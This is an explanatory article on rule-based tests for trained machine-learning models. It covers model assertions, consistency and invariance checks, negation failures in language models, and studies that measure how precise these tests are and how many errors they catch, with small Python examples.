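# Rule-based tests for trained machine-learning models

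## What a model test is and how it differs from a metric

A model test checks whether a trained machine-learning model shows one specified behaviour. The developer writes down a condition that the model's outputs should meet, runs the model on a set of inputs, and counts how often the outputs break it. For example, a sentiment model reads a review and returns a score for how favourable it is. One reasonable condition is that the score should stay the same when a name in the review is swapped for another. The idea comes from software engineering, where developers have long checked programs with small automatic tests.

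A rule is the condition written as code, and the failure rate is the share of test cases that break it. A metric, by contrast, is a number that summarises performance over a whole dataset. The most familiar metric is accuracy, the share of answers that are right, which developers normally compute on examples they held back from training.

### Logic that nobody wrote

In ordinary software a programmer writes the logic. A function that recognises leap years contains a line about years divisible by 100, and anyone who doubts the function can read that line. A trained model has no such line. Its developer chooses a general-purpose formula with a great many adjustable numbers, the parameters, and supplies examples together with their right answers. A training program then runs the formula on the examples, measures how far the outputs fall from the answers, and nudges the parameters in whatever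 direction shrinks the gap, many times over. For examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), training adjusts the parameters θ to make this quantity small:

(1/n) · Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_θ is the model and L is a penalty for a wrong output. The expression has no term for names or grammar. The parameters can encode any pattern that lowers the average penalty, sound or not. A mistake on rare inputs adds so little to the average that training does little to remove it.

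Researchers have found logic inside trained models that no engineer would have designed. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied open-weight language models (models whose parameters anyone can download) that often wrongly answer questions containing a negation. The models had internal components that process negation correctly, but other components in the later layers promoted simple shortcuts instead. Accuracy improved greatly when the researchers switched off the components that promoted shortcuts.

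A unit test runs one small piece of a program on an input and compares the output with the value the programmer expects. *How to Test Machine Learning Code and Systems* (Yan, 2020) gives an example from a program that learns to predict which Titanic passengers survived. One function computes Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed a group is. For a group with seven cases of one kind and one of the other, the test passes if the function returns 1 − (7/8)² − (1/8)², or about 0.219. Programmers can test the training code this way but not the trained model, because no formula gives the correct survival probability of, for example, a 38-year-old woman travelling first class.

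A model cannot be split into units and tested one piece at a time. For example, it has no separate "negation function" that a tester could run alone. In *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) point out that the behaviours of interest emerge from the system as a whole, and that low accuracy may come from the data, the training program or the underlying software library, often in combination.

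Model tests also need a different pass mark from software tests. According to Packt's *Testing and evaluation*, a unit test returns true or false and a software company accepts no known defects, whereas validating a model returns a metric. Every useful model makes some errors, so a model test that demanded perfection would usually fail. Developers often set a tolerable failure rate in advance, and choosing it takes judgement.

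### The oracle problem

Every test needs a way to decide whether an output is right. Software engineers call this the test oracle, and it may be a human label, a stored answer or a rule. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate it with the leap-year function. If the function returns "false" for 1900, the tester has to know that 1900 was not a leap year to confirm the result. That answer is easy to find, but for most real programs nobody has recorded the right answers, and working them out takes a lot of work. This is the oracle problem. In the worst case, as *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) explains, checking an output means redoing the program's work.

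The problem is older than modern machine learning. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) traces the phrase "non-testable" systems to the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker in 1982. The problem is severe for trained models because people build them to answer questions that nobody has answered yet. A shop that scores a million reviews a day may have human labels for a few thousand old ones, and it can measure accuracy only on those.

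A rule can reveal some errors even when the correct answers are unknown. Suppose a model scores a review 0.9 with one name in it and 0.4 with another. If the name should make no difference, at least one score is wrong, and the developer knows this without a label. But a rule can miss errors, because two identical scores may both be wrong. Mughal and Bilal give an example of a partial check: any year a function reports as a leap year must be divisible by 4. This check would detect the error if the function reported 2023 as a leap year, but not if it reported 1900, which is divisible by 4 but was not a leap year.

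Mughal and Bilal also suggest asking how one would defend any oracle's verdict. For a rule about names in reviews, the defense is usually the developer's own understanding of the task, which can be mistaken.

### Evaluation and testing

In August 2020, the machine-learning engineer Jeremy Jordan distinguished model evaluation from model testing, which practitioners tended to conflate. Jordan used "evaluation" for the metrics and plots that summarise performance on held-out data, and "testing" for explicit checks of behaviours that the model should follow. Shortly afterwards, Yan summarised Jordan's wider point by saying that machine-learning tests check learned logic rather than the written logic that software tests check.

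Yan's Titanic project includes both evaluation and a model test. The evaluation requires accuracy above 0.82 on passengers the model has not seen. The model test changes a passenger's ticket number and requires the predicted chance of survival to stay the same.

A model test differs from a metric in how much the developer decides beforehand. For a test, the developer names a behaviour and sets a standard for it, so a failure identifies what went wrong, though not why. For a metric, the developer uses the dataset as it is, and a value of 94% means little without another model's value to compare it with. The distinction is not sharp, because a test's failure rate is also a number, and accuracy on a small set of negated sentences is much like a failure rate.

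Jordan wants metrics and model tests to run in parallel on every new model. Teams commonly adopt a new model if it beats the old one on the same dataset. This comparison ranks the two models but doesn't show what will change for users after the switch. A trained model can also make errors without crashing. A new version can score better overall but worse on a critical group of inputs, acquire a gender bias from a newly added dataset, or bring back a fault that the team had already fixed. Many teams look for such problems by reading through the model's worst mistakes and sorting them by hand. Jordan sees this as a manual form of testing, which written tests make systematic. Metrics are still necessary because tests cover only the behaviours that somebody thought to specify.

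### How an average conceals a failure

Suppose a team has 10,000 labelled test items, of which 100 are negated sentences such as "the room was not clean". The old model gets 94.0% of all items right and the new one gets 94.6%, so the team would normally adopt the new one. But on the negated sentences, accuracy has fallen from 98% to 70%.

| Items | Number | Old model's errors | New model's errors | Effect on accuracy |
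|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated sentences | 100 | 2 | 30 | −0.28 points |
| Everything else | 9,900 | 598 | 510 | +0.88 points |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 540 | +0.60 points |

The change in overall accuracy is the average of the changes within each group, weighted by the group's share of the data. Negated sentences make up 1% of the items, so a fall of 28 points among them lowers overall accuracy by only 0.28 points, and a modest improvement on the other items more than offsets it. If the new model had got every negated sentence wrong, overall accuracy would still have been 93.9%.

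Chance is a poor explanation for the drop on negated sentences. If one treats the two runs as independent samples, the drop is nearly six standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation), while the overall gain is less than two. The team therefore has better evidence that the new model is worse at negation than that it is better overall. In a model test on the same 100 sentences with a tolerance of, say, 5%, the old model would have passed and the new one would have failed.

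Gains and losses also cancel out in real comparisons. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 public comparisons in which a language model and a compressed version of it had answered the same items. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of these comparisons, but in 128 of those 145 they got different items right. This is evidence that equal average accuracy does not imply equal behaviour, but many of the differences may be roughly random, so the count does not show that any particular skill suffered.

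Ordinary updates can also make a model fail on problems it used to solve. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined five updates within families of open-weight models, each of which raised average accuracy by between 4 and 20 points. On HumanEval, a small set of programming problems, each new version failed on 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that its predecessor had solved. Sheng and Lu call these failures "negative flips".

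One response, proposed in *The Flaw of Averages* (2025), is to report a second summary number alongside accuracy that measures how evenly performance is spread across a benchmark's subject areas. A team could then see that its average is unrepresentative, but it would still have to find out which behaviour had failed, and a subject area is much broader than a behaviour.

### Benchmark accuracy and simple negation tests

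In the invented example, scoring the 100 negated sentences separately would have revealed the problem. A well-known case from 2020 shows that even scoring a subset separately can miss a problem.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the CheckList method for testing language models, examined two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. Both had been trained further on SST-2, a benchmark of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and they scored 92.7% and 94.8% on it. About 18% of the benchmark's validation items contain some form of negation. On those items the models scored 91.5% and 93.9%, about a point below their overall results. Someone who saw only these figures would conclude that both models could handle negation.

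The researchers then ran the models on short, plain sentences about air travel.

| Type of sentence | Example | BERT failure rate | RoBERTa failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion word, no negation | "That cabin crew is extraordinary." | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Negated negative | "The food is not poor." | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 84.8% | 7.2% |
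| Negated positive, with neutral words between | "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 74.0% | 30.2% |

In the top row, both models handled airline sentences without negation almost perfectly, so their training on film reviews explains little of their trouble with negation. The two models did not fail equally. RoBERTa handled the simplest negations well and failed mainly when other words separated the "not" from what it negated. Ribeiro and colleagues also ran tests on which the right answer was "neutral", and both models failed more than 95% of them. Those results are little evidence about negation, because both models had learned only the labels "positive" and "negative".

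The gap probably exists because a film review containing "not" usually has other words that indicate the verdict, so a model can label it correctly while making little use of the "not". The plain sentences lack those other words. *SYNTHEVAL* (2024) later reported a similar pattern for two sentiment models that scored 92.4% and 91.0% on SST-2 but did badly on some simple negation templates.

Models newer than BERT and RoBERTa still have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave eight of them pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one between 37% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. The figure was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Anthropic's Claude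 Sonnet 5. The task differs from sentiment scoring, so these rates do not show whether models have improved since 2020. The negated questions are also odd, and a model might treat the "not" as a mistake.

"What is not the capital of Spain?" has too many right answers to list, so the researchers checked only that the second answer differed from the first. The failure rates they measured are valid whatever the cause. Yoon and colleagues think the models suppress the original answer too weakly, while Zhou and colleagues blame competing shortcuts.

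### Three forms of check

Developers have three main ways to write a check when right answers are scarce. They can apply a rule to outputs the model has already produced (a model assertion), such as that a predicted delivery date must not fall before the order date. They can change an input and check that the output stays the same (an invariance test) or changes in a known direction (a directional test). Or they can test one basic skill with inputs so simple that the right answer is obvious (a minimum functionality test), as Ribeiro and colleagues did with "The food is not poor".

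## Rules applied to outputs the model has already produced

A model assertion checks outputs that a model has already produced. It needs neither labels nor altered inputs, so developers can run it on every prediction a deployed model makes. This matters for systems such as traffic cameras and self-driving cars, which produce far more predictions than people could check.

The term "model assertion" comes from ordinary software. Since the 1940s, programmers have written assertions into their code. An assertion is a line stating a condition that must be true at that point, for example that a list is not empty. A program normally stops when an assertion fails, whereas a failed model assertion only marks an output as suspect, and the developer decides what to do next.

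A workshop paper, *Model assertions for debugging machine learning* (2018), introduced model assertions, and Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) developed the idea in full in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*. Another early version, *Debugging Machine Learning via Model Assertions*, used true-or-false assertions like those in software, whereas the 2020 paper allows an assertion to return a number instead.

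### The severity score

In the 2020 definition, a model assertion is any function that takes a list of recent inputs and outputs from one or more models and returns a severity score. A score of 0 means the function detected no problem. Kang and colleagues call this an abstention because it does not certify the output as correct. A higher score means a worse problem of that type, such as four vanishing cars in a frame instead of one. Only the order of the scores matters, so a problem scored 4 need not be twice as bad as one scored 2. For a yes-or-no rule, the developer writes a function that returns only 0 or 1.

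The researchers built OMG (short for "OMG Model Guardian"), a Python library for such rules. A developer registers a function, and OMG runs it after each run of the model and records any errors. Several people can add rules to the same collection, including people who know the subject but did not build the model. A team can also connect a rule to an automatic response, such as switching off an autopilot. Kang and colleagues had not thoroughly tested the rules in systems that must react within a fixed time, though they can also be run later on stored data.

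### Comparing two sensors

Many self-driving cars carry both cameras and LIDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. One model finds objects in the camera image and draws a flat box around each. Another finds objects in the LIDAR measurements and draws three-dimensional boxes. Kang and colleagues learned from contacts at a self-driving car company that the two models sometimes disagreed, and wrote a rule to detect this. It projects the LIDAR boxes onto the camera image and counts those that overlap no camera box. In Python, the counting step looks roughly like this:

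```
def unmatched_lidar_boxes(lidar_boxes, camera_boxes):
    count = 0
    for box in lidar_boxes:
        if not any(overlaps(box, c) for c in camera_boxes):
            count += 1
    return count
```

If the LIDAR model finds three vehicles and the camera model finds only two of them, the function returns 1. Either the camera model has missed a vehicle or the LIDAR model has reported one that isn't there, but the score does not show which. The check assumes that both sensors cover the same stretch of road, since a vehicle outside the camera's view would cause a false alarm.

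The loop checks only the LIDAR boxes for a match, not the camera boxes. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, mention a billboard with a picture of a car on it, which a perception system might mistake for a real car. If only the camera model made this mistake, there would be no LIDAR box to check and the function would return 0. A second loop over the camera boxes would fix that, but comparing the two models cannot reveal an object that both have missed.

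### Rules about what is physically plausible

Some rules need only one model and a little knowledge of the world. In *Data Management for ML-based Analytics and Beyond*, Kang, Guibas and colleagues give several that take fewer than ten lines of code. A car should not be more than 10 metres in the air or travel faster than 120 miles per hour. A predicted house price should not be negative, yet a standard regression model trained on Boston house prices broke this rule for two test houses.

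For traffic cameras, the researchers wrote a rule that three vehicle boxes should not all overlap one another. Two boxes often overlap because one car partly hides another, but three heavily overlapping boxes usually mean the model has drawn several boxes around a single vehicle. The rule is specific to this application, since boxes around people in a crowd often overlap.

The published code for this rule tries every ordered choice of three boxes, so it counts each overlapping group six times. This multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. But the search takes time, because a frame with 100 boxes has a million combinations. Kang and colleagues point out that a faster version is possible.

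Breaking a rule of this kind is not always an error. The same paper describes testing a small translation model with the rule that no word should appear twice in a row in the translation. The model broke the rule on 6.4% of the test set. This is a failure rate, not an error rate, because correct English sentences can contain "had had" or "that that".

### The consistency interface

Many useful rules require something to stay the same over time, and writing each one from scratch would be repetitive. OMG therefore has an interface for them. The developer supplies two functions and a number:

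- An identifier function, Id(y), returns a name or number for the thing that output y describes, such as the person whose face is on screen.
- An attributes function, Attrs(y), returns the properties that should not change for that thing, such as the person's hair colour.
- A time threshold, T, gives the shortest time in seconds for which a thing should plausibly be present or absent.

The library generates two kinds of check from these. The attribute check requires that if Id(y) = Id(y′), then Attrs(y) = Attrs(y′). The time check allows each identifier at most one change, from absent to present or the reverse, within any window of T seconds.

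The attribute check suits a project that Kang and colleagues took from a lab studying bias in television news. The lab had more than ten years of footage and used models to label each face with an identity, a gender and a hair colour. It had no automatic way to find errors. In their conference talk, Kang and colleagues showed how the interface would treat a few such outputs:

| Identifier | Time | Gender | Hair colour |
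|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Male | Brown |
| 1 | 2 | Male | Black |
| 1 | 4 | Female | Brown |
| 2 | 5 | Male | Grey |

The model gives the first person two genders and two hair colours, so both attributes fail the check. The library can also propose the most common value as a correction, here "male" and "brown", and developers can use these corrections for retraining. The check would miss a hair colour that was wrong every time, because consistency rules can only find errors that make the outputs disagree.

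Inconsistent labels can be dangerous. US investigators found that before a fatal crash, the software in an Uber test vehicle reclassified a pedestrian several times, switching between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and so could not predict the pedestrian's path. A rule that a tracked object must keep its class would flag such switches, although nobody has shown that it would have prevented the crash.

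### A car that vanishes for one frame

The time check is well suited to catching a fault that Kang and colleagues noticed in traffic-camera video, where the boxes around cars flickered on and off. Suppose the camera records 30 frames a second and the developer sets T to one second.

| Frame | 100 | 101 | 102 | 103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is car 7 in the model's output? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

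Car 7 disappears between frames 101 and 102 and reappears between frames 102 and 103, a thirtieth of a second later. The check fails because the car's presence has changed twice within a second. If a car drives into view and stays, its presence changes only once, so the check passes. The check also fails if a car appears for only one frame. The researchers call the first fault "flicker" and the second "appear".

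The hard part is deciding whether the car in frame 103 is the same car as in frame 101. The model's boxes don't identify individual cars, so the identifier function has to match boxes by position. In the later paper, Kang and colleagues match two boxes if their intersection over union, the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is at least 0.5. If a box 100 pixels wide moves 20 pixels sideways, the ratio is 80/120, or 0.67, and the boxes match. If it moves 40 pixels, the ratio is 60/140, or 0.43, and they do not. The function would then treat a fast car that flickers as two different cars, and the flicker check would miss the error.

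Matching boxes by position requires frequent frames. Kang and colleagues did not use the flicker rule on nuScenes, a public dataset of driving scenes, because it has only two frames a second. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 14 metres in one second, so its boxes two frames apart might not overlap.

### A heart rhythm that changes back too soon

The same time check works on medical recordings. Models can detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Researchers told Kang and colleagues that the models' labels could switch rapidly back and forth. European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal before a doctor reports atrial fibrillation, so the researchers set T to 30 seconds and used the predicted rhythm as the identifier.

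Suppose a model labels the first 20 seconds of a recording as normal, the next 12 seconds as atrial fibrillation, and the rest as normal. The identifier "atrial fibrillation" appears at 20 seconds and disappears at 32 seconds, and the check fails because these changes are 12 seconds apart. Either the atrial fibrillation label or the normal labels around it could be wrong.

The 30-second limit is a diagnostic convention, and a heart may really beat irregularly for only 12 seconds. The rule is sound if the model is meant to report what a doctor would diagnose, but it could raise false alarms if the model is meant to describe the rhythm at every moment.

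### Precision in the original evaluation

Kang and colleagues tested six rules in four domains: television news, traffic video, self-driving cars and heart recordings. They wanted to know how much code each rule takes and how often it is right. For each rule, they drew 50 flagged cases at random and checked by hand whether the model had made an error.

The table below gives their results. The line counts in brackets include shared helper functions. The last column adds the exact 95% confidence interval for a sample of 50.

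| Rule | Lines of code | Model errors among 50 flagged cases | 95% interval for precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: a face keeps its attributes within a scene | 7 (39) | 50 | 93–100% |
| Heart: no change and change back within 30 seconds | 23 (50) | 50 | 93–100% |
| Flicker: a vehicle does not briefly vanish | 18 (60) | 48 | 86–100% |
| Appear: a vehicle does not briefly appear | 18 (35) | 44 | 76–95% |
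| Overlap: three vehicle boxes do not overlap | 14 (28) | 50 | 93–100% |
| Sensors: camera and LIDAR agree | 11 (28) | 49 | 89–100% |

Every rule took fewer than 25 lines, excluding helper functions, and precision ranged from 88% to 100%. For the four consistency rules, the paper also gives a looser count that includes errors in the identifier function, and all four reach 100% on that count. The stricter count is more useful to someone looking for model errors, because it shows that in 6 of the 50 "appear" cases the model was right and the developer's matching of boxes had failed.

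A rule that scores perfectly on 50 cases may still have imperfect precision. If its true precision is p, the chance that 50 random flagged cases are all real errors is p⁵⁰. The lower end of the interval is about 0.93 because that is the value of p at which this chance is 2.5%. At 93% precision, 7 of every 100 flags would be false alarms, which is a minor problem when a person reviews the flagged cases later but a serious one when each flag makes a car brake.

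How the researchers chose the data matters more than the sample size. The lab supplied 50 hour-long segments of television news that it already knew to be problematic, and precision depends on how common errors are. Suppose a rule flags half of all clips that contain an error and 1% of clips that do not. If 20% of clips contain an error, about 93% of the flags are correct. If only 1% do, the figure falls to about 34%, although the rule and the model's behaviour on each kind of clip are unchanged. The 100% precision on television news is therefore weak evidence about precision on ordinary footage.

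The models in the driving and traffic tests were also poor by the standards of their task. The researchers ran a camera model on video after training it only on still photographs. Its mean average precision, a common score for object detectors that runs from 0 to 100, was 34.4 on the traffic video and 10.6 on the driving scenes. With a camera model that weak, a disagreement between camera and LIDAR is very likely to involve a real error. A better model would make fewer errors, but false alarms from bad matching or different fields of view might be just as frequent.

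### Errors made with high confidence

Most models attach a confidence score to each output. People often monitor a model by reviewing the outputs with the lowest scores, but this misses errors with high scores.

Kang and colleagues checked whether their rules could find errors the model had made with high confidence. For each of the three traffic-video rules, they took the ten flagged errors with the highest confidence and ranked each by confidence among all the boxes the model had drawn. Some errors were as high as the 94th percentile, so only 6% of the boxes had higher confidence. A reviewer who started with the lowest-confidence boxes would have to check nearly all of them before reaching these errors.

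The result shows that the rules catch some errors that uncertainty-based monitoring would miss, but not how many, because the researchers deliberately looked at the ten most confident errors. The flicker figures also need care, because a car that vanishes from the output has no box and so no confidence score. The researchers instead used the average score of the boxes in the surrounding frames, which measures the model's confidence just before and after it missed the car.

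*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) supports the point about missed objects. The researchers tested ways to detect when a LIDAR model had missed a road user ahead of the car, using 6,019 frames from nuScenes, 15% of which contained a miss. One method ranked frames by their highest confidence score, treating those with lower scores as more suspect. The researchers measured each method by the chance that it ranked a random frame with a miss as more suspect than a random frame without one. For the confidence method, this chance was 0.436, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The researchers think this is because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, so at least one is likely to have a high confidence score.

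The highest score in a frame is a crude measure, and a method that assessed each object separately might do better. Missed objects are hard to detect in any case. The researchers' own monitor, a small network trained on labelled data to read the LIDAR model's internal activity, scored 0.704. When they set it to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, it also raised an alarm on 76% of the frames without one.

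### How many errors the rules find

A rule's precision does not show its recall, the share of all real errors that it flags. A rule could be right every time it flags an error and still find only one error in a thousand. Kang and colleagues did not measure recall for model errors. The closest figure in their paper comes from a check on human labels, where a rule caught 4 of 32 mistakes.

Naik, Stein and colleagues did measure it in *TorchQL* (2023), which is probably the closest thing to an independent replication. They built a tool for writing rules as database queries and ran it on the outputs of OneFormer, then a leading vision model, for 15,000 frames of city driving.

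The researchers developed their rule in stages to find pedestrians whom the model had suddenly stopped detecting. They began with the 4,591 frames in which the model had detected at least one pedestrian, then kept the 3,638 where the number of pedestrians changed from one frame to the next. Many of these changes were not errors, because people walk in and out of view. The final rule required a pedestrian to be detected near the centre of the first frame and again in the second, but not in the third. It flagged 627 frames.

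The researchers then applied the final rule to all types of object. Labels existed for 113 of the flagged frames, and the model had missed an object in 71 of these, a precision of 63%. The labelled data contained 1,388 objects that the model had got wrong, so Naik and colleagues put the recall at 5.1%. A second rule flagged vehicles with implausibly high speeds. It was right in all 36 flagged frames that had labels, but its recall was only 2.6%. Even if the two rules found no errors in common, together they would have caught less than 8% of the model's errors.

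The precision of 63% is well below the 96% that Kang and colleagues found for flicker. One likely reason is that the flicker rule requires the object to come back, which is good evidence that it was there all along. The later rule flags any object that disappears, including a cyclist who has just passed behind a van. Another possible reason is that OneFormer was a much stronger model than the one in the 2020 tests. The comparison cannot separate these causes, but it shows that a small change in a rule may greatly affect how far a developer can trust it.

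Recall was higher for another model Naik and colleagues studied, which fills in missing measurements in patients' records. They hid some known measurements, had the model fill them in, and flagged values far outside the patient's usual range. Seven rules of this kind caught about 40% of the errors.

More flexible methods can find some of the errors that simple rules miss. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) ran the flicker, appear and overlap rules on LIDAR outputs, excluded everything they flagged, and then found more errors with a system called Fixy. Fixy learns from existing data what normal outputs look like.

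### Later uses

The sensor-agreement idea has reached test vehicles. Aslam and colleagues built a system that runs several different perception models side by side and compares their lists of objects. When one model deviates too far from the others, the system stops using that model's output and records the raw sensor data for later analysis. A majority vote can suggest which model is wrong, but only if there are at least three. The vote fails if most of the models make the same mistake, so the system also has a monitor for unfamiliar objects. If the monitor raises an alarm, the car switches to a simpler program that recognises objects by their size and shape.

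Rules of this kind are also used outside driving. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a study of current practice, found that some teams write what they know about their field as explicit assertions. Many of these assertions check totals rather than single outputs. For example, if about 10% of cases should be positive, a team may check that the model predicts "positive" about 10% of the time. Such a check can detect a broken model, but it misses errors that cancel out. Some teams also wanted to write rules for specific scenarios. The data company Databricks has published an example notebook, *Model assertions*, that uses a small Python package to apply such rules to house-price data.

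A hand-written rule can also be too simple for its task. Some recent driving models describe their reasoning in words before they choose a path, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compared ways to check that the words and the path agree. A rule-based check did worse than every language model that judged the same cases with information about lane positions. The best judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reached an F1 score of 0.82 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Without the lane information, the same model scored 0.61, so the result is at least as much evidence for the value of that information as for the weakness of rules. In one case, a driving model described a small move to the left and then chose a path that ended 6.58 metres to the right of straight ahead. A rule that measures from the car's initial heading would flag this as a contradiction. But on a road that curves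 to the right, a car can move left within its lane and still end up well to the right, so the rule needs to measure from the lane.

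## Rules that compare outputs before and after a changed input

A model assertion can check only the outputs a model has already produced. A developer who can also run the model can change an input in a chosen way, run the model again and compare the two outputs. Software engineers call a rule for this comparison a metamorphic relation. The most common forms are invariance tests and directional tests.

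### The general form

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed the method for ordinary programs in *Metamorphic Testing*. They suggested building new tests from those a program had already passed, which testers usually ignored. One of their examples is a program that finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range it searches. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, a faulty version correctly finds 25 in sixth place. The tester then searches for its neighbours, 18 and 40, which must be in fifth and seventh place. The program reports that neither is in the list, because it skips one number too many whenever it moves to the upper half.

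Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation for any number of inputs. For two inputs it reads:

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the model, x₁ is the source input and x₂ is the follow-up input, made by altering x₁. If the input relation R_in holds between x₁ and x₂, then the output relation R_out must hold between f(x₁) and f(x₂). If R_in does not hold, the rule does not apply, and any failure the test reports is a false alarm.

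*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides a test into four steps: choose source inputs, transform them, run the model on all the inputs, and check the relation. The transformation may depend on the output for the source input, as in the list example, where the tester needed the position of 25 to find its neighbours.

These steps don't need labels, because the tester compares the model's outputs with each other. Any unlabelled text, image or record can therefore be a source input, and one relation yields as many tests as there are suitable inputs.

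### Exact and loose relations

A program f that squares numbers must satisfy f(x) = f(−x), because a number and its negative have the same square. If the program returns 9 for 3 and 8 for −3, it certainly has a bug.

Relations about language rarely have a proof. Cho and colleagues, for example, tested the rule that paraphrasing a text should not change its label. The task was natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered "neutral" for the original text and "entailment" for a paraphrase. The researchers judged "neutral" to be right because the text did not show that the man it described was performing, and he could have been playing at home. They could detect the failure without that judgement, but they had to trust that the second text was a true paraphrase.

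Whether a loose relation is valid also depends on the type of output. Zheng and colleagues suggest changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" and requiring the same label. This works if the only labels are "positive", "neutral" and "negative", but it would be a bad rule for a model that returns a score, since "excellent" is stronger praise than "good".

Which rule applies also depends on what the model is for. Liao (2024), in *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models*, points out that a surveillance system should recognise an object whatever its size, whereas a model that assesses the size of vegetables should not ignore size.

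### An invariance test in code

Jordan illustrates invariance with two sentences for a sentiment model: "Mark was a great instructor" and "Samantha was a great instructor". The Python function below runs such a test. It assumes the model returns a label and the probability that the sentence is positive.

```
import re

def name_swap_fails(model, sentence, old, new, tolerance=0.1):
    changed = re.sub(rf"\b{old}\b", new, sentence)
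    if changed == sentence:
        return None
    label_1, p_1 = model(sentence)
    label_2, p_2 = model(changed)
    return label_1 != label_2 and abs(p_1 - p_2) > tolerance
```

The `\b` marks restrict the swap to whole words, so "Mark" becomes "Samantha" but "Market" stays as it is. The function would still turn "Mark my words" into "Samantha my words". The CheckList library avoids some of these mistakes by using a language parser to find personal names first. Replacing Mark with Samantha also changes the gender, so a failure could come from either change. It would also turn "Mark loved his course" into "Samantha loved his course", which may refer to someone else's course. Replacing Mark with Paul avoids both problems.

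The function returns `None` if the sentence does not contain the name. Ribeiro and colleagues use the same convention in CheckList and leave such cases out of the failure rate. If they counted as passes and only a thousand of a million reviews mentioned Mark, the failure rate could not exceed 0.1%, even if the model failed on all thousand.

The last line contains the rule that Ribeiro and colleagues used for all their invariance tests: a case fails if the label changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1. For the two research models they tested on sentiment, they treated probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3 as neutral. With those boundaries, the rule works as follows on three invented cases:

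| Probability before | Probability after | Labels | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.69 | Neutral, then positive | 0.05 | Pass |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | Neutral, then positive | 0.15 | Fail |
| 0.70 | 0.98 | Positive both times | 0.28 | Pass |

The first case passes because its score changes only slightly, within the 0.1 tolerance, even though the change crosses a label boundary. The third case's score changes much more, but it passes because the label stays the same. That is reasonable if users see only the label. If a shop ranks its reviews by score, the developer should drop the label condition and fail any change above the tolerance.

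### How closely the outputs must match

Developers can compare labels exactly, but numbers usually need a tolerance, if only for rounding. In other cases, developers can compare a property of the outputs. For image search, *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) proposes altering the query image and requiring the top results to belong to the same category as the original query, even if the search returns different images.

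Free text is harder to compare, because two answers can have the same meaning and no words in common. Cho and colleagues used a small language model to score the similarity of each pair of answers, treating scores above 0.8 as similar and scores below 0.4 as dissimilar. They chose these thresholds by examining trial results by hand, and kept only 75% of the real failures in order to reduce false alarms. Such scores can be wrong in either direction. For example, "Take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" share most of their words and might score as similar, though the difference could be dangerous.

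A model can also break a rule by chance. Zheng and colleagues note that an LLM may answer the same prompt differently on different runs, sometimes even with settings meant to remove randomness, because of how the software and hardware work. A developer can measure this variation by running each unchanged input twice. If the two answers differ in 5% of cases, a failure rate of 6% after a name swap is little evidence that the name matters.

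### Steering angles in rain and fog

A looser tolerance raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) showed in *DeepTest* how large this effect can be. They tested three models that had placed second, third and sixth in a self-driving contest run by the education company Udacity. Each model received camera images and returned a steering angle. The researchers added artificial rain or fog, blurred the images, changed the brightness, or shifted and rotated the picture slightly, assuming that the car should still steer in much the same way.

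Requiring identical angles would have caused many false alarms, because a driver can safely take a bend at slightly different angles. The researchers used this rule instead:

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θₜ is the model's angle for the altered image, and θ̂ is the angle a human driver chose for the original. MSE is the model's mean squared error on unaltered images, and λ sets the tolerance. The rule needs one human label for each original image, but the same label can be used for every altered version.

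| Tolerance λ | Failures with simple changes | Failures with fog | Failures with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 |

Loosening the tolerance, with the same models and images, cut the number of failures with simple changes from more than 23,000 to 3. A failure count therefore means little without the tolerance. The main results use a generous setting, λ = 5. One model had a mean squared error of 0.06 on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees, the car's maximum steering angle. By these figures, its angle could be wrong by nearly 14 degrees without breaking the rule.

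At that setting the researchers counted 6,339 failures, including some from combined changes. They inspected the images and judged 130 of the failures, about 2%, to be false alarms. They called this judgement subjective, and they had also built the tool. The failures were also spread unevenly across models, since one model produced 4,112 of the 4,448 failures with fog.

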